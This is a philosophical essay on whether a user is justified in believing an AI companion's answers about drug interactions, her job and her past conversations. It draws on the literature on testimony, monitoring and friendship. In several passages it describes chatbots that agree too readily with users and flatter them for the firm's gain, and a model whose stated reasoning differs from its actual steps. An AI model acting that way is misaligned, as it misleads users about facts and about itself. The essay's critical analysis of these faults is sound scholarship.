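The source also changes over time. Heersmink, de Rooij and colleagues, in *A phenomenology and epistemology of large language models*, report that ChatGPT dated the *Mona Lisa* to 1815 when one of them asked in March 2023, and to 1502 when he asked again in July. The later answer was better, but a user who had stopped asking would not have known about the change, and changes for the worse can be just as hard to notice. The philosopher Susan Schneider, in *Chatbot Epistemology*, calls this the challenge of diachronic justification. She argues that when developers adjust a model's parameters, they make a different system even if the name stays the same, and that findings about the old system do not carry over without further study.

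Taken strictly, this would require Ana to discard her record at every update, which seems too severe, since successive versions of a model usually have a lot in common. She could more reasonably discount the record, for example by counting each of her twenty old answers as half an answer. Her expected accuracy would then fall from 95% to about 92%, and the lower bound from 87% to about 76%. Even this would require her to know that the model had been updated.

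Answers also depend on wording. "Can I take ibuprofen with ramipril?" and "Ibuprofen's fine with my tablets, isn't it?" ask for the same fact, but a model may answer them differently. Companions make this worse because the software may add remembered conversations to whatever the user types. After six months of talk about her blood pressure and her sister, Ana's Leo works from different input than a new customer's Leo, so how reliable the app has been for another user is only a rough guide to how reliable it is for her.

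Published test scores would save Ana the work. Heersmink and colleagues mention that GPT-4 outperformed most human candidates on legal and medical exams, according to its maker, OpenAI. But a published score is testimony, so on the strict positive-reasons condition Ana could not base her trust on it. Fricker's version would let her use it if she had grounds for trusting the tester, and those grounds are stronger for an independent laboratory than for a firm describing its own product. Even then, the model was tested without Leo's persona and stored memories, and Leo may be built on a related model rather than the one tested.

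### Magnus on the usual ways of judging a source

People judge websites and strangers' posts without calculating anything. In *On trusting chatbots*, Magnus (2025) discusses five ways they do this and argues that none of them works for chatbots.

Readers can rely on an established authority, but Magnus thinks a chatbot cannot be one, because it produces sentences without regard to whether they are true. Readers can also go by style, since a person who writes like a physicist has usually learned some physics. Language models break that link, because their training gives them an expert's manner whether or not the content is right. Checking whether the content is plausible helps only to rule out absurd answers. If little is at stake, a person's sincere assertion of something plausible may be reason enough to believe it. Magnus says a chatbot gives no such reason, because it does not distinguish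 asserting from guessing.

Another method is to test a source on what one already knows and then trust it on the rest. This works with an ordinary source because it would be a coincidence if the source were reliable only on what the reader already knew. Magnus tried it on ChatGPT in 2023 with the James-Rudner-Douglas thesis, which only a handful of papers mention by that name. When he asked about the thesis directly, ChatGPT replied that it had no information. If he first asked about a better-known related argument, it answered fairly well and then produced several paragraphs about the thesis, which were often terrible. A reader who had checked the first answer would have trusted the second more and been misled.

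The last method is to consult several sources. Magnus thinks that asking the same chatbot twice, or asking two chatbots, adds little. In 2023 a judge fined two lawyers who had submitted cases invented by ChatGPT. One of them had asked ChatGPT whether the cases were real, and it had answered that they were. Magnus also sees little point in asking a chatbot if the reader is going to consult reliable sources anyway.

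Much of this assumes that a chatbot has a model of discourse but no model of the world. Magnus considers contrary evidence from Kenneth Li and colleagues, who trained a language model on records of Othello games and found that it had formed an internal representation of the board. He answers that their model was trained only on games, whereas a chatbot is also trained on Shakespeare criticism and all kinds of other writing, so any model of the board is only a small part of its model of discourse.

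That answer has become harder to maintain. In March 2025, researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, traced how one of its general-purpose models added two numbers. The model combined a rough estimate of the total with an exact calculation of the last digit, so it was working out the sum rather than only imitating talk about sums. Heersmink and colleagues cite earlier work by Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark as evidence that models can learn to recognise when their own output is false. Developers now also train models on whether a program runs or a proof passes a computer's check, so training no longer rewards only resemblance to existing text.

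This evidence counts against Magnus's claim that a chatbot's output can at best be indifferent to truth, but it counts less against his practical advice. A model can represent much of the world and still write just as fluently about what it has got wrong, and models differ widely in how often they guess. Testing a source on familiar topics probably works better than it did in 2023, but it still works best within one kind of question. Magnus concludes that nobody should trust a chatbot without a reason she could explain clearly, though he does not claim to have proved that chatbots are untrustworthy. A track record on the right kind of question would be such a reason.

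### Schneider's two standards

Schneider is more negative, and argues that beliefs based on chatbots currently fail both the reliabilist and the access internalist standards of justification. Reliabilists hold that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that reliably yields true beliefs, even if the believer doesn't know how the process works. Access internalists hold that only things the believer is aware of can justify her belief.

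Schneider cites invented answers, biased training data, sycophancy and the fact that nobody can see how a model reaches its outputs as evidence against the models' reliability. The last is not evidence of unreliability. As she says herself, most people have no idea how their visual system works, and reliabilists still hold that people gain knowledge by seeing. The other faults do matter to a reliabilist, but how much depends on how often they occur for a given model and kind of question. Schneider wrote mainly about the models of August 2024, and later ones are considerably more accurate. She also says that any verdict should be relative to a particular system, which allows for a model that is reliable about drug interactions but poor at recalling what a user said in March.

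Her internalist standard has four parts, which she credits to a suggestion by Steven Gubka. The user must be able to tell, or at least be confident that knowledgeable experts can tell:

1. how the system generated the output;
2. where the "reasons" it used came from;
3. that nobody has tampered with it;
4. how to trace what went wrong when an answer is incorrect.

Ordinary users can't do any of this themselves. Schneider thinks citations don't solve the problem, because the models she examined often added them after composing the answer. She also doesn't think users can rely on experts. Firms keep the details of their models secret, and their employees may feel pressure not to publicise defects. The experts who traced the addition found that the model's steps were not the ones it gave when asked. Even they needed a few hours to analyse a prompt of a few dozen words.

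Companions add to Schneider's worry. She compares their users to a frog in slowly heating water that never notices the danger. A user who sees the chatbot as a friend may come to trust what it says and depend on it, and its maker gains when she stays longer. If that is right, a user like Ana could feel surer of Leo every month without checking any of its answers, and reductionists would say she had gained no new reasons to believe it.

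### Would the same conditions rule out a doctor?

A patient who believes her doctor about ibuprofen does not know how the doctor's brain produced the advice, and neither does any neuroscientist. Heersmink and colleagues point out that human thinking can be opaque too. The patient can ask for reasons, but people sometimes give reasons they thought of afterwards, as the model did with its sum. She can't rule out that a drug company's hospitality influenced the prescription. If the advice turns out wrong, an inquiry may find the faulty test result or the missed line in her notes, so the doctor does better on the fourth condition than on the other three.

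Schneider accepts a physician's word as a source of justification and allows people to defer to experts. But examiners and licensing bodies vouch for a doctor on the basis of her training, exam answers and conduct with patients, without examining how her brain produces her answers. If that kind of evidence is good enough for a doctor, it should in principle be good enough for a chatbot, even if nobody can explain how the chatbot arrived at a particular answer. So the four conditions, read strictly, exclude the doctor as well as Leo. A looser reading would admit any system that independent examiners had tested well enough.

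Leo would still fail on the looser reading. Ana's doctor is qualified to give the kind of advice Ana wants, and a regulator can stop the doctor from practising if she gives it badly. As far as Ana knows, nobody has tested the version of Leo she uses, with its persona and six months of her conversations in memory, on drug interactions. She could start testing it herself by asking it twenty questions about them and having a pharmacist check the answers. That could give her some reason to believe Leo's next answer about a drug combination, but none to believe its judgment about her job.

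## Is there a default right to believe a companion?

Few users will check twenty of a companion's answers with a pharmacist. According to non-reductionists, they may not need to, because a hearer may believe a speaker unless she has reason to doubt him. Whether this right extends to Leo depends on why people would have it towards one another.

### Reid, Coady and Burge

Thomas Reid compared testimony with perception. Someone who sees a chair believes it is there without first establishing that her eyes are reliable, though she would reconsider if she learned that the room was full of stage props. Reid thought nature had similarly disposed people to tell the truth, to believe what they hear, and to sense when a speaker is not to be trusted. He added that if trust came from experience, it would grow with age, but it is strongest in childhood.

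A common objection to trusting testimony as we trust our senses is that people can lie, unlike the objects we see. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Christopher Green replies that fake objects can deceive the eyes too, and that a testifier could be a reliable robot with no freedom to deceive. The robot example suggests that a source of testimony need not be a free agent. But Green stipulates that the robot is reliable, and Reid's theory gives no such assurance about Leo. Ana is disposed to believe Leo just as she is disposed to believe people, but in Reid's theory the matching disposition to tell the truth belongs to human speakers.

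C. A. J. Coady argued in his 1992 book *Testimony* that a community's reports could not be mostly unrelated to the facts. He imagined a visitor to Martians who made such reports. The visitor could never work out which of their words meant "tree", because they would use it as often where there were no trees as where there were some. So if people can understand a community's reports, many of the reports must be true. This argument gives Ana little reason to believe Leo. Leo's words already have meanings because of how people use English, so she could understand Leo perfectly even if most of its statements about drug interactions were false.

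Tyler Burge gave the most ambitious argument in 1993. His Acceptance Principle holds that a person is entitled to accept what she finds intelligible and what someone presents as true, unless she has stronger reasons not to. An entitlement, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Tyler Burge* explains, is a right to believe that does not consist in having reasons, and its holder need not understand it. Graham (2016), in *Sincerity and the Reliability of Testimony*, reconstructs Burge's argument for the principle:

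1. An intelligible message presented as true is a sign of a rational source, because such messages come from beings with beliefs, intentions and reasons.
2. A rational source is a sign of truth, because such a being forms mostly true beliefs and corrects its errors.
3. So an intelligible message presented as true is a sign of truth.

Each sign can mislead in a particular case. For example, a rational person may have good reasons to lie. Burge answers that one function of reason is to present the truth regardless of anyone's interests. A liar acts against that function, and a hearer may presume that a speaker is not lying unless something suggests otherwise.

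Graham accepts the principle but doubts that the nature of reason supports it. Something can have a function without performing it reliably. The function of sperm is to fertilise eggs, and hardly any do. Much of what people report depends on perception, and Burge no longer holds that perception must be reliable. Graham also argues that Burge's argument supports the idea that reason's function is to give the thinker true beliefs, but not that it might also be to give other people true statements. Asserting something is an action, and people weigh practical reasons when they act, so someone can lie without reasoning badly. Graham agrees that speakers are usually sincere, but if this is a contingent fact about human social life, it does not automatically extend to machines.

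### Does a language model meet Burge's condition?

Burge's argument can apply to non-human sources. As Graham says, the source could be a Martian or an intelligent blob, so Leo isn't excluded merely for being a machine.

Leo's sentences certainly seem intelligible. *The outputs of LLMs are meaningless* defends the opposite view, but even if its title is too strong, a default right to believe Leo also requires Leo to be a rational source. *Are language models rational?* (2024) sets out the easiest argument that models have beliefs: they seem to know that Paris is the capital of France, and knowing something involves believing it. It is harder to establish that a model's internal states are beliefs, even if they represent the world. Imagination also represents things, but someone who imagines being a head chef has made no mistake, whereas a false belief is defective. In *Does ChatGPT Have a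 Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein look at dispositions to act as well as internal representations, since beliefs normally guide action. Millière and Buckner (2026) observe in *The Philosophy of Language Models* that the dispute stems from deeper disagreements about language and cognition, so it is unlikely to end soon.

Perhaps the rational source is instead the many people who wrote the model's training text. A distinction of Alvin Goldman's, which Graham uses against Burge, poses a problem for this view. Memory is conditionally reliable, meaning that it produces mostly truths if mostly truths went in. Testimony can pass on what a speaker knows because it preserves content in a similar way. A language model often does not preserve content. It can draw on accurate leaflets about ibuprofen and ramipril and still produce a false sentence about taking them together, which none of the writers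 wrote. The writers' rationality then does not guarantee that the sentence is true.

Even if Leo were rational, Ana would have a default right to believe what it says only if its function were to present truth. Developers trained the underlying model partly to produce replies that people prefer, and Leo's maker profits when Ana returns. Burge thinks a hearer may presume sincerity only if she has no special reason to suspect that other interests influence what she is told. Ana has such a reason if she knows how companies make money from companions.

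Burge does leave one way to defend Ana. He ties entitlement to normal conditions, which for understanding speech are roughly those in which humans evolved language and the hearer learned hers. A hearer outside these conditions keeps the entitlement as long as she has no reason to think she has left them. Someone who believed a chatbot posing as a human pharmacist could therefore be entitled to her belief. But Ana learned English from people and knows that Leo is a program, so she has a reason to think the conditions are unusual. She could answer it with evidence that such programs are accurate on questions like hers, but then she would no longer be relying on a default right alone. Burge regarded the default as a starting point anyway, and wondered, with some exaggeration, whether it ever settles the matter for anyone over eleven.

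### Gullibility and monitoring

Jennifer Lackey uses an example to argue against any purely default right. Someone sees aliens drop a notebook that appears to be in English, and reads in it that hungry tigers have eaten some of the aliens' friends. She has no reason to doubt this, but for all she knows, the writing only resembles English, or aliens write such things as jokes. Lackey concludes that the reader is not justified in believing it. Green replies with the example of a traveller who suddenly finds herself in a strange place and sees objects through what looks like a window. It might be a screen showing something far away, yet many philosophers would say she is justified in believing what she sees.

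People's reactions to both cases differ, so neither settles the dispute. On Lackey's own hybrid view, the hearer needs some reasons of her own, though only enough to make relying on the speaker not irrational, and the speaker must actually be reliable. Lackey thinks only persons testify, but her two conditions are still a useful test for Leo. Ana is much better placed than the notebook's reader because she knows that Leo writes ordinary English and that chatbots answer many everyday questions correctly. She therefore probably has the modest reasons Lackey requires. Her justification then depends on whether Leo is reliable about drug interactions, which she can't tell from the conversation.

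A hearer's background knowledge can also mislead her. Smith (2023) argues in *Doxastic Justification and Testimonial Beliefs* that people automatically process testimony using what they already know about the topic, the speaker and how people talk. In Smith's view, even if a hearer has a default right to believe testimony, her belief is justified only if she forms it in a right way. If Ana unconsciously takes Leo's precise, unhesitating manner as a sign of knowledge, as she would a friend's, her belief rests partly on a link between style and expertise that Magnus found doesn't hold for language models.

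Fricker objected that non-reductionists excuse hearers from monitoring speakers. Sanford Goldberg's character Polyanna illustrates her concern. Polyanna never considers that anyone might be lying or mistaken, and she would believe people even if she had excellent reason not to. Even when she happens to believe something true from an honest speaker, it seems wrong to call her justified.

Goldberg and David Henderson replied that non-reductionists can condemn Polyanna too. They can require a hearer to be disposed to notice and respond to defeaters, without also requiring evidence that the speaker is reliable. Having this disposition is different from having a reason to believe the speaker, just as having a working smoke alarm is different from having checked the house for fire. A reductionist could object that the silence of a working alarm is itself evidence that there is no fire. The Internet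 Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that, after Fricker's published reply, the dispute may concern little more than whether a theory that requires so much monitoring should still be called "anti-reductionism".

Both sides would then ask whether Ana can monitor Leo at all. Herbert (2025), in *Testimonial monitoring and the redundancy challenge*, distinguishes two kinds of monitoring. In the first, the hearer attends to outward signs such as the speaker's tone or fidgeting. In the second, the hearer only compares the statement with what they already believe. Goldberg thinks hearers do the second constantly, without being aware of it. In a text conversation the outward signs are mostly missing, so Ana depends heavily on the comparison. But she knows no pharmacology, and "ibuprofen is safe" conflicts with nothing she believes.

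### Herbert's redundancy challenge

Herbert argues that monitoring may not be necessary even between people. His target is the reliabilist who says that hearers must monitor because their beliefs would otherwise be unreliable. The argument runs as follows:

1. For a reliabilist, a way of forming beliefs justifies them if it tends to produce true ones.
2. Social norms press speakers to tell the truth. Liars feel guilt, their victims resent them and others disapprove, and a known liar may lose standing or help. Most people also come to follow the norm for its own sake.
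3. So most speakers are honest, and most of what they say is true.
4. So a hearer who believed everything would form mostly true beliefs.
5. So monitoring is not needed for reliability.

Herbert compares this to drawing marbles blindfolded from a jar of 90 red and 10 blue ones. Drawing blind yields mostly red marbles, as inspecting each one would.

Experiments on lie detection add to the challenge. Students usually watch short video clips of strangers, half of whom are lying, and judge whether each speaker is honest. Guessing or calling every speaker honest would give 50% accuracy. Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo reviewed 384 research samples in 2006 and found accuracy within a few points of 50%. On average, judges accepted about 61% of the truths and 53% of the lies. Michaelian, to be generous to Fricker, assumed a typical accuracy of 57%.

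People tend to assume that speakers are honest, so they judge honesty more accurately when fewer speakers lie. Timothy Levine and colleagues tested this in 1999 by recording truthful and deceptive statements and editing them into sequences that were 25%, 50% or 75% honest. Accuracy was highest in the 75% sequence and lowest in the 25% one. A defender of monitoring could say that ordinary life is at least as honest as the 75% sequence, but Herbert points out that blind trust would then be reliable too.

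The defender might reply that monitoring is *more* reliable than blind trust, and that justification requires the most reliable method available. Herbert thinks this demands too much. If a shop began selling spectacles that improved on normal eyesight, people without them would still know what they saw. If Katya remembers eating pasta three nights ago and tells Fatima, Fatima can know it without reading Katya's food diary, though the diary would make her safer. Herbert leaves room for monitoring to be worthwhile and for Polyanna to be criticised, but anyone who faults her for being irrational or intellectually careless is appealing to more than reliability.

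### Does monitoring matter more with a companion?

The second step of Herbert's argument does not apply to Leo. If Leo misleads Ana, it feels no guilt and has no friends to lose. Commercial pressure and training for correctness may still make most of its statements true, and the cause of a high base rate of truth does not matter for Herbert's purposes. But a social norm gives some reason to expect honesty on almost any subject, while a model's accuracy can vary widely between subjects, so someone has to measure it for each one.

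The third step also has a gap between honesty and truth, since honest speakers make mistakes. Among people the gap is often small, because they mostly talk about things they know. It matters much more with companions, which fail mainly by making errors or agreeing too readily, and seldom by anything like lying. The lie-detection results are also hard to apply to companions. They concern signs of deceit in strangers' faces and voices, and Herbert grants that they may not test a hearer's ability to notice that a claim conflicts with what she knows. A pharmacist, for example, would spot Leo's mistake from the text alone.

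A formula shows when monitoring is worth the trouble. Let *b* be the base rate of truth, *h* the share of true statements that the hearer accepts, and *f* the share of false statements that she accepts. The share of accepted statements that are true is then

*bh* / (*bh* + (1 − *b*)*f*).

Iizuka's model of a careful user is the special case in which the user is equally good at accepting truths and ignoring falsehoods. Blind trust is the case in which *h* and *f* are both 1, so the result is *b*. The table compares blind trust with a fairly good monitor and with someone who does no better than the average judge in Bond and DePaulo's review. The base rates and the good monitor's figures are illustrative, not measured.

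| Base rate of truth | Blind trust | Good monitor (*h* = 0.9, *f* = 0.3) | Average lie-detection judge (*h* = 0.61, *f* = 0.53) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 95% | 98% | 96% |
| 80% | 80% | 92% | 82% |
| 65% | 65% | 85% | 68% |

If 95% of statements are true, even good monitoring may not be worthwhile. Out of 100 statements, it saves the hearer from 3.5 false beliefs on average but makes her miss 9.5 truths. If 65% are true, it saves her from 24.5 false beliefs and makes her miss only 6.5 truths.

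The table also shows where Herbert's argument depends on people being poor monitors. Suppose a method must yield at least 80% true beliefs to count as reliable. At a base rate of 65%, blind trust and the average lie-detection judge both fail this standard, but the good monitor passes. Monitoring is then necessary for reliability. So a reliabilist can consistently say that Ana need not monitor Leo on subjects where it is nearly always right, but must do so where it is often wrong, if she is able to.

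She may not be, because an agreeable companion raises the false-acceptance rate. Monitoring by comparison works when false statements clash with the hearer's beliefs. If Leo's errors come from agreeing with Ana, they fit her beliefs, and she may accept them as readily as truths. With *h* and *f* both at 0.9 and a base rate of 65%, 65% of the beliefs she forms are true, the same as if she had trusted Leo blindly. Her belief that she was right to leave her job is most exposed to this problem, since Leo learned about the job from her.

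### Does evidence of sycophancy defeat the default?

Suppose Ana has a default right to believe Leo, and then reads that researchers have found chatbots too ready to agree with their users. This gives her a reason to doubt Leo in general rather than any particular claim, but it affects some of Leo's statements more than others. She had complained about her job for weeks before Leo approved of her resignation. A sycophantic system would have approved whether or not she was right to resign, so the finding defeats her justification for believing Leo's verdict. If she asked neutrally what she had said about her sister in March, Leo had no opinion to echo, so the finding matters much less. How much it matters for Leo's answer about ibuprofen depends largely on whether her question suggested that answer.

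She could recover some justification with further evidence, such as tests showing that her version of Leo rarely gives in to users who are wrong. Leo's assurance that it never flatters her would not be enough, because a system that flatters its users might well say the same.

Philosophers disagree about whether users who have never heard of sycophancy keep a default right to believe a companion. Burge wrote in 1997 that defeaters must be available to the person, and Herbert takes this to mean that she must have those reasons and be able to access them. On that reading, an uninformed user could keep an entitlement that a neighbour who has read about sycophancy has lost, even though the same app gave them both the same answer. Other philosophers also count reasons that a person *should* have. For example, a landlord who leaves a gas inspector's letter unopened is hardly justified in believing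 that the boiler is safe.

Unlike the landlord, who has a duty to read the letter, most companion users have no duty to follow AI research, so a finding in a journal does not seem to defeat an ordinary user's belief by itself. The case is different if the app displayed a clear warning about flattery and she dismissed it unread, or if she is about to give someone else medicine based on what Leo told her. A general notice that AI can make mistakes matters less, because she could read it and still take Leo's agreement as independent support for her own opinion.

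Some users have read about sycophancy but do not think of it when it matters. Goldman's early reliabilism covers them by adding a condition that no other reliable process available to the believer, such as recalling evidence she already has, would have led her to drop the belief. If Ana read about sycophancy in the spring and would have doubted Leo's praise had she remembered it, her belief fails this condition. Goldberg's requirement is stricter because it concerns how she would respond to evidence she may never meet. If she would still believe Leo's praise while reading the article, she is in Polyanna's position, whether or not she ever reads it.

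## Is friendship a reason to believe what a companion says?

Ana may object that Leo is her friend, and that people don't check what their friends say with a pharmacist. To test this, suppose that Maya, a human friend she has known for ten years, tells her the same four things as Leo. Maya's friendship could be evidence that she is honest and well informed. It could also matter because a friend gives her word and has to answer for it. Or Ana could be obliged to believe Maya because they are friends, even where the evidence points the other way.

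### A friend's care as evidence

Maya wants Ana to be well, so Ana has some reason to expect honest advice from her. Croce and Jope, in *Understanding Friendship*, set out an argument of Sanford Goldberg's that develops this thought. Anyone who values a thing has practical reasons to preserve it and to avoid damaging it, which Goldberg calls value-reflecting reasons. In Maya's case:

1. Maya values her friendship with Ana.
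2. Lying to Ana would damage the friendship, so Maya has a practical reason to tell her the truth.
3. Ana knows that Maya values the friendship.
4. So Ana has a reason to expect the truth from Maya.

This is a reason to think that Maya is honest, but not that she knows about medicines. It also doesn't rule out kind lies. If Maya thinks that Ana was rash to leave her job, saying so might harm the friendship more than a lie that Ana is unlikely to discover. But friendship does tend to make Maya better informed about Ana. Maya has met the employer, and she may remember that Ana had a kidney infection last winter, which a stranger would have to ask about.

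Leo also has plenty of information about Ana, though all of it comes from her. It is much less clear that Leo has anything like Maya's motive. In *With Friends Like These*, Lott and Hasselberger (2025) accept the common view that software does not care about its users. They explain that it produces sympathetic replies by finding patterns in the user's text or voice, sorting them into preset categories of emotion, and adjusting its reply to the category. When Ana types that she is frightened, a soothing reply shows that the software has classified her message, not that anything wishes her well.

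The odds form of Bayes' rule makes this more exact. Suppose a system that really cared about Ana and one trained only to sound caring would each tell her that it cared 95% of the time. The likelihood ratio is then 1, so claim (d) doesn't change the odds that the system cares about her. Maya's behaviour can be better evidence because indifferent people seldom imitate it. If a close friend would drive across town at two in the morning with probability 0.6, and a mere acquaintance with probability 0.03, the drive multiplies the odds that Maya is a close friend by 20. Leo also answers at two in the morning, but it would do that for any subscriber.

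Leo's maker wants to keep Ana's subscription, so a weaker version of Goldberg's argument applies to the firm. Maya is honest partly because she wants the friendship to last and partly because she cares what happens to Ana. The firm's commercial motive resembles only her wish for the friendship to last.

Suppose Leo's developers stopped rewarding replies that users liked, and instead rewarded replies that pharmacists judged correct and that left users better off three months later. If the training worked, Leo's advice would follow Ana's interests. A friend's care makes their advice worth having for the same reason, so training could in principle replace care as a reason to believe Leo. The feeling itself isn't necessary, since a well-trained pharmacist who is bored with the job is still a better source on ramipril than a loving relative without that training.

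A lot would depend on what the developers measured. If they asked only how users felt after three months, Leo might learn to tell everyone that they were right to leave their jobs. Ana also couldn't tell from Leo's manner whether it had received the better training, because a system trained only to please would sound just as kind. She would need to know how Leo had done in tests. A friend's care usually carries over to situations that nobody planned for. Maya would drop the subject of the job if Ana suddenly stopped making sense, but somebody would have to find out how far Leo's trained disposition extends.

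Valerie Tiberius, a philosopher who studies well-being, argues in the University of Minnesota's *Has Being Human Fallen Out of Style?* that present chatbots cannot care about people and so cannot be ideal friends, but that they can still give helpful advice. She also warns that they are agreeable and flattering. On this view, Ana might have good reason to take some of Leo's advice, but not because of Leo's affection.

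### Giving one's word

When Maya says "Believe me", she is taking responsibility for what she says, not citing her record of being right. On the assurance view, this gives Ana a reason to believe her. Moran (2005), in *Getting Told and Being Believed*, holds that this reason differs in kind from ordinary evidence. Graham illustrates the difference in a review of Moran's later book, *The Exchange of Words*. If you watch your host get up for another beer, you have evidence that there is beer in the fridge. If he tells you there is, he has also taken responsibility for the truth of your belief. Graham objects that the host's assurance is also evidence, as many philosophers use the word, though of a distinctive kind.

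In *Telling as Inviting to Trust*, Hinchman (2005) argues that to tell a person something is to invite him to trust you. He bases this on how refusing a speaker's word can slight her. In his example, a man plainly needs to know the time, and a woman tells him it is noon. If he carries on as though she had given him no reason to think so, he slights her. If he had merely overheard her telling someone else, he could ignore her words without slighting her. Hinchman holds that the speaker intends her hearer to gain access to a reason for belief just by recognising this intention. The hearer gains access by understanding her, but he acquires the reason only if he trusts her. Other facts can still defeat that reason, such as the fact that he saw her bang her watch against a lamp-post.

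In return, the hearer may ask the speaker to back up what she said. If she can't, she has misled him and he may blame her. Speakers sometimes try to avoid this responsibility. In one of Hinchman's examples, Stephen wants Anna to realise that she was cruel to her mother, but he doesn't want a row. So he muses, as if to himself, that some of the remarks seemed a bit cruel. He hopes this will persuade her without his having to defend the accusation to her.

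A critic may ask why taking responsibility for a statement should make it more likely to be true. Faulkner (2021), in *The presumption of assurance*, acknowledges that speakers lie and say things they have no authority to back up, but answers that a telling gives hearers a reason to believe it once they trust it. Putriningrum, in *The Importance of Sincerity*, considers an assurance weak support by itself, because a hearer may not be able to tell what even a sincere speaker is committed to. These doubts seem fair. If a speaker would lose something by being wrong, though, a hearer can treat that as evidence for what she says.

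A friend has more to lose if her assurance is wrong. If Ana ends up in hospital because she relied on Maya's assurance about ibuprofen, Maya will have to face her. But the assurance view doesn't require friendship, since the woman with the watch could have been a stranger.

If Ana asks Leo to back up its claim, she will get a fluent reply, but it is harder to see how she could hold Leo responsible. Álvarez and Espinosa (2024), in *El valor de las creencias testimoniales ante los quasi-testimonios*, take up Butlin and Viebahn's point that nobody can sanction current systems. A system may be sensitive to whether people find it credible, but losing credibility isn't bad for it.

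Moran's version also requires freedom. Krista Lawlor quotes his claim that a telling has its special value "only as a free declaration", and notes that he says little in his book about what this freedom involves. On any account of it, it is doubtful that Leo freely takes on a responsibility when it produces a sentence about ibuprofen. Nickel describes a variant that relies less on the speaker's commitment. On this view, anyone who makes an assertion invokes a shared norm, such as that people should assert only what they know, and the norm entitles hearers to believe the speaker. This would entitle Ana to believe Leo only if the norm applied to Leo, which depends on whether machines can make assertions.

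Leo's maker could instead publish a commitment that Leo's answers about drug combinations will match a national formulary, and promise to compensate anyone harmed by an answer that doesn't. Ana would then have an assurance from people who can be held to it. But the assurance would cover a whole class of answers, and nobody at the firm would have considered her particular question.

Hinchman imagines someone who says that the Liar Paradox is older than St Paul, adds "don't take my word for it", and names an ancient book to look in. This speaker asserts the claim but doesn't invite the listener to trust them. On that account, a firm that prints "check important information" under the chat box has declined to give its word, and Ana has at most the evidence that such programs are often right. Meanwhile, the character on the screen tells her that it would never mislead her. Claim (d) sounds like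 the assurance that the firm has refused to give, but Ana can't hold anyone to it.

### Trust and social norms

Some philosophers base their account of testimony on trust, because an assurance does nothing for a hearer who doesn't trust the speaker. Álvarez and Espinosa use Faulkner's distinction between predictive and affective trust. You trust someone predictively when you depend on her doing something and predict that she will. You trust her affectively when you depend on her doing it and expect your dependence to motivate her. Ana trusts the last bus home predictively, but she trusts Maya affectively if she has no other way home from hospital and expects Maya to come for that reason.

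On this theory, affective trust in a speaker is reasonable because of the same social norms of honesty that Herbert appeals to, and those norms do not apply to chatbots. Álvarez and Espinosa conclude that what looks like trust in a chatbot is only prediction, like a driver's reliance on a speedometer, and that the chatbot's output imitates testimony. They reject even Freiman and Miller's intermediate term, "quasi-testimony", because they consider the resemblance to testimony superficial.

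This seems right about the kind of trust that suits Leo, but it doesn't settle how much Ana can learn from Leo. Álvarez and Espinosa begin with a child in chronic pain who had seen 17 doctors. He got an accurate diagnosis only after his mother entered his medical records into ChatGPT. They also grant that chatbots' answers are usually as accurate as an expert's could be. They worry that a user who calls a chatbot reliable will soon run out of answers if someone keeps asking how she knows.

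They admit that the same can happen with a human source. But they think human sources differ because people belong to a community whose members answer to one another for what they believe and pass on. That community can also test chatbots, though. If a hospital pharmacist tested Leo and published the results, Ana would be relying partly on the pharmacist's word, and the pharmacist is subject to all the norms that don't apply to Leo.

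Ana's dependence could also affect Leo's output. She might ask about ibuprofen in passing one evening, and on another evening add that she has the tablet in her hand. If systems like Leo reliably gave fuller warnings to people who were about to act, it would help users to say when they were about to. But they would still only be predicting how the system responds, and Ana's trust that Maya will come to the hospital is not just a prediction.

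### Believing a friend against the evidence

Simon Keller and Sarah Stroud have independently argued that friendship can require more than this. They defend epistemic partiality, which means thinking better of a friend, or believing them more readily, than the evidence alone supports.

In Keller's example, Eric has agreed to hear his friend Rebecca read her poems at a café where the poetry is nearly always bad. He would expect a stranger's poems there to be bad. Keller thinks that Eric, as Rebecca's friend, should not expect her poems to be bad, and should listen in a way that makes him more likely to think they are good. Stroud imagines hearing that your friend Sam slept with someone and then heartlessly ignored that person's calls. She thinks a good friend would question the story more than a detached observer would, and would look for a kinder interpretation.

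Stroud's reasons are that friendship rests on esteem for a friend's character and involves a lasting commitment to it. Keller's are that friends need real support, and that someone who only acts supportive isn't fully providing it. Kawall (2013) observes in *Friendship and Epistemic Norms* that neither asks friends to ignore evidence altogether. Eric may listen sympathetically and still conclude that the poems are no good.

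In *Giving the Benefit of the Doubt*, Faulkner (2018) imagines a case where the evidence suggests that your friend has murdered her estranged partner. She tells you truthfully that she is innocent; someone has cleverly framed her. If you had equally good evidence that an instrument was broken, you would have to reject its readings. But Faulkner thinks that you could reasonably believe your friend, and could even come to know from her that she is innocent.

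One explanation is that friendship raises the stakes. Wrongly thinking your friend guilty could end the friendship, so you need stronger evidence to conclude that she is. Faulkner replies that a clever enough frame-up could meet any standard short of certainty. In his own explanation, friendship only gives you a practical reason to set aside your belief in her guilt and look for other explanations, such as that someone stole the knife. Unless the evidence obliges you to think her guilty, you may end up justifiably suspending judgement, and you can then learn the truth by trusting her. Trusting her involves presuming that she says she is innocent because she knows it. Faulkner thinks your belief in her innocence is reasonable because of this trust, which does not require friendship.

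Faulkner also thinks evidence rarely obliges anyone to believe anything. That seems too permissive, because a juror who reflected for long enough could then suspend judgement about almost any defendant. Croce and Jope raise a related objection to views that allow different standards of evidence for friends and for other people. They regard using different standards in this way as motivated reasoning, a standard example of irrationality.

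Other critics deny that friendship calls for biased belief. Kawall points out that friends can notice different things without being unreasonable, just as a whisky drinker and a beer drinker notice different bottles in the same pub. Eric may notice a clever metaphor in Rebecca's poem that he would have missed in a stranger's. But a biased friend may fail to see that someone's drinking has become a problem. Kawall thinks partiality belongs in a friend's hopes and actions. Eric can expect the poems to be bad, hope that they aren't, and still come and listen carefully. If Rebecca learned that he would have admired them however bad they were, his praise would no longer reassure her.

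Stroud also cites psychological studies in which couples who idealise each other are more satisfied. Kawall objects that the researchers used people's ratings of themselves as the standard of truth. If a man rates his own honesty at 9 out of 9 and his partner gives him 6, the researchers would count her rating as an illusion, though she may be right.

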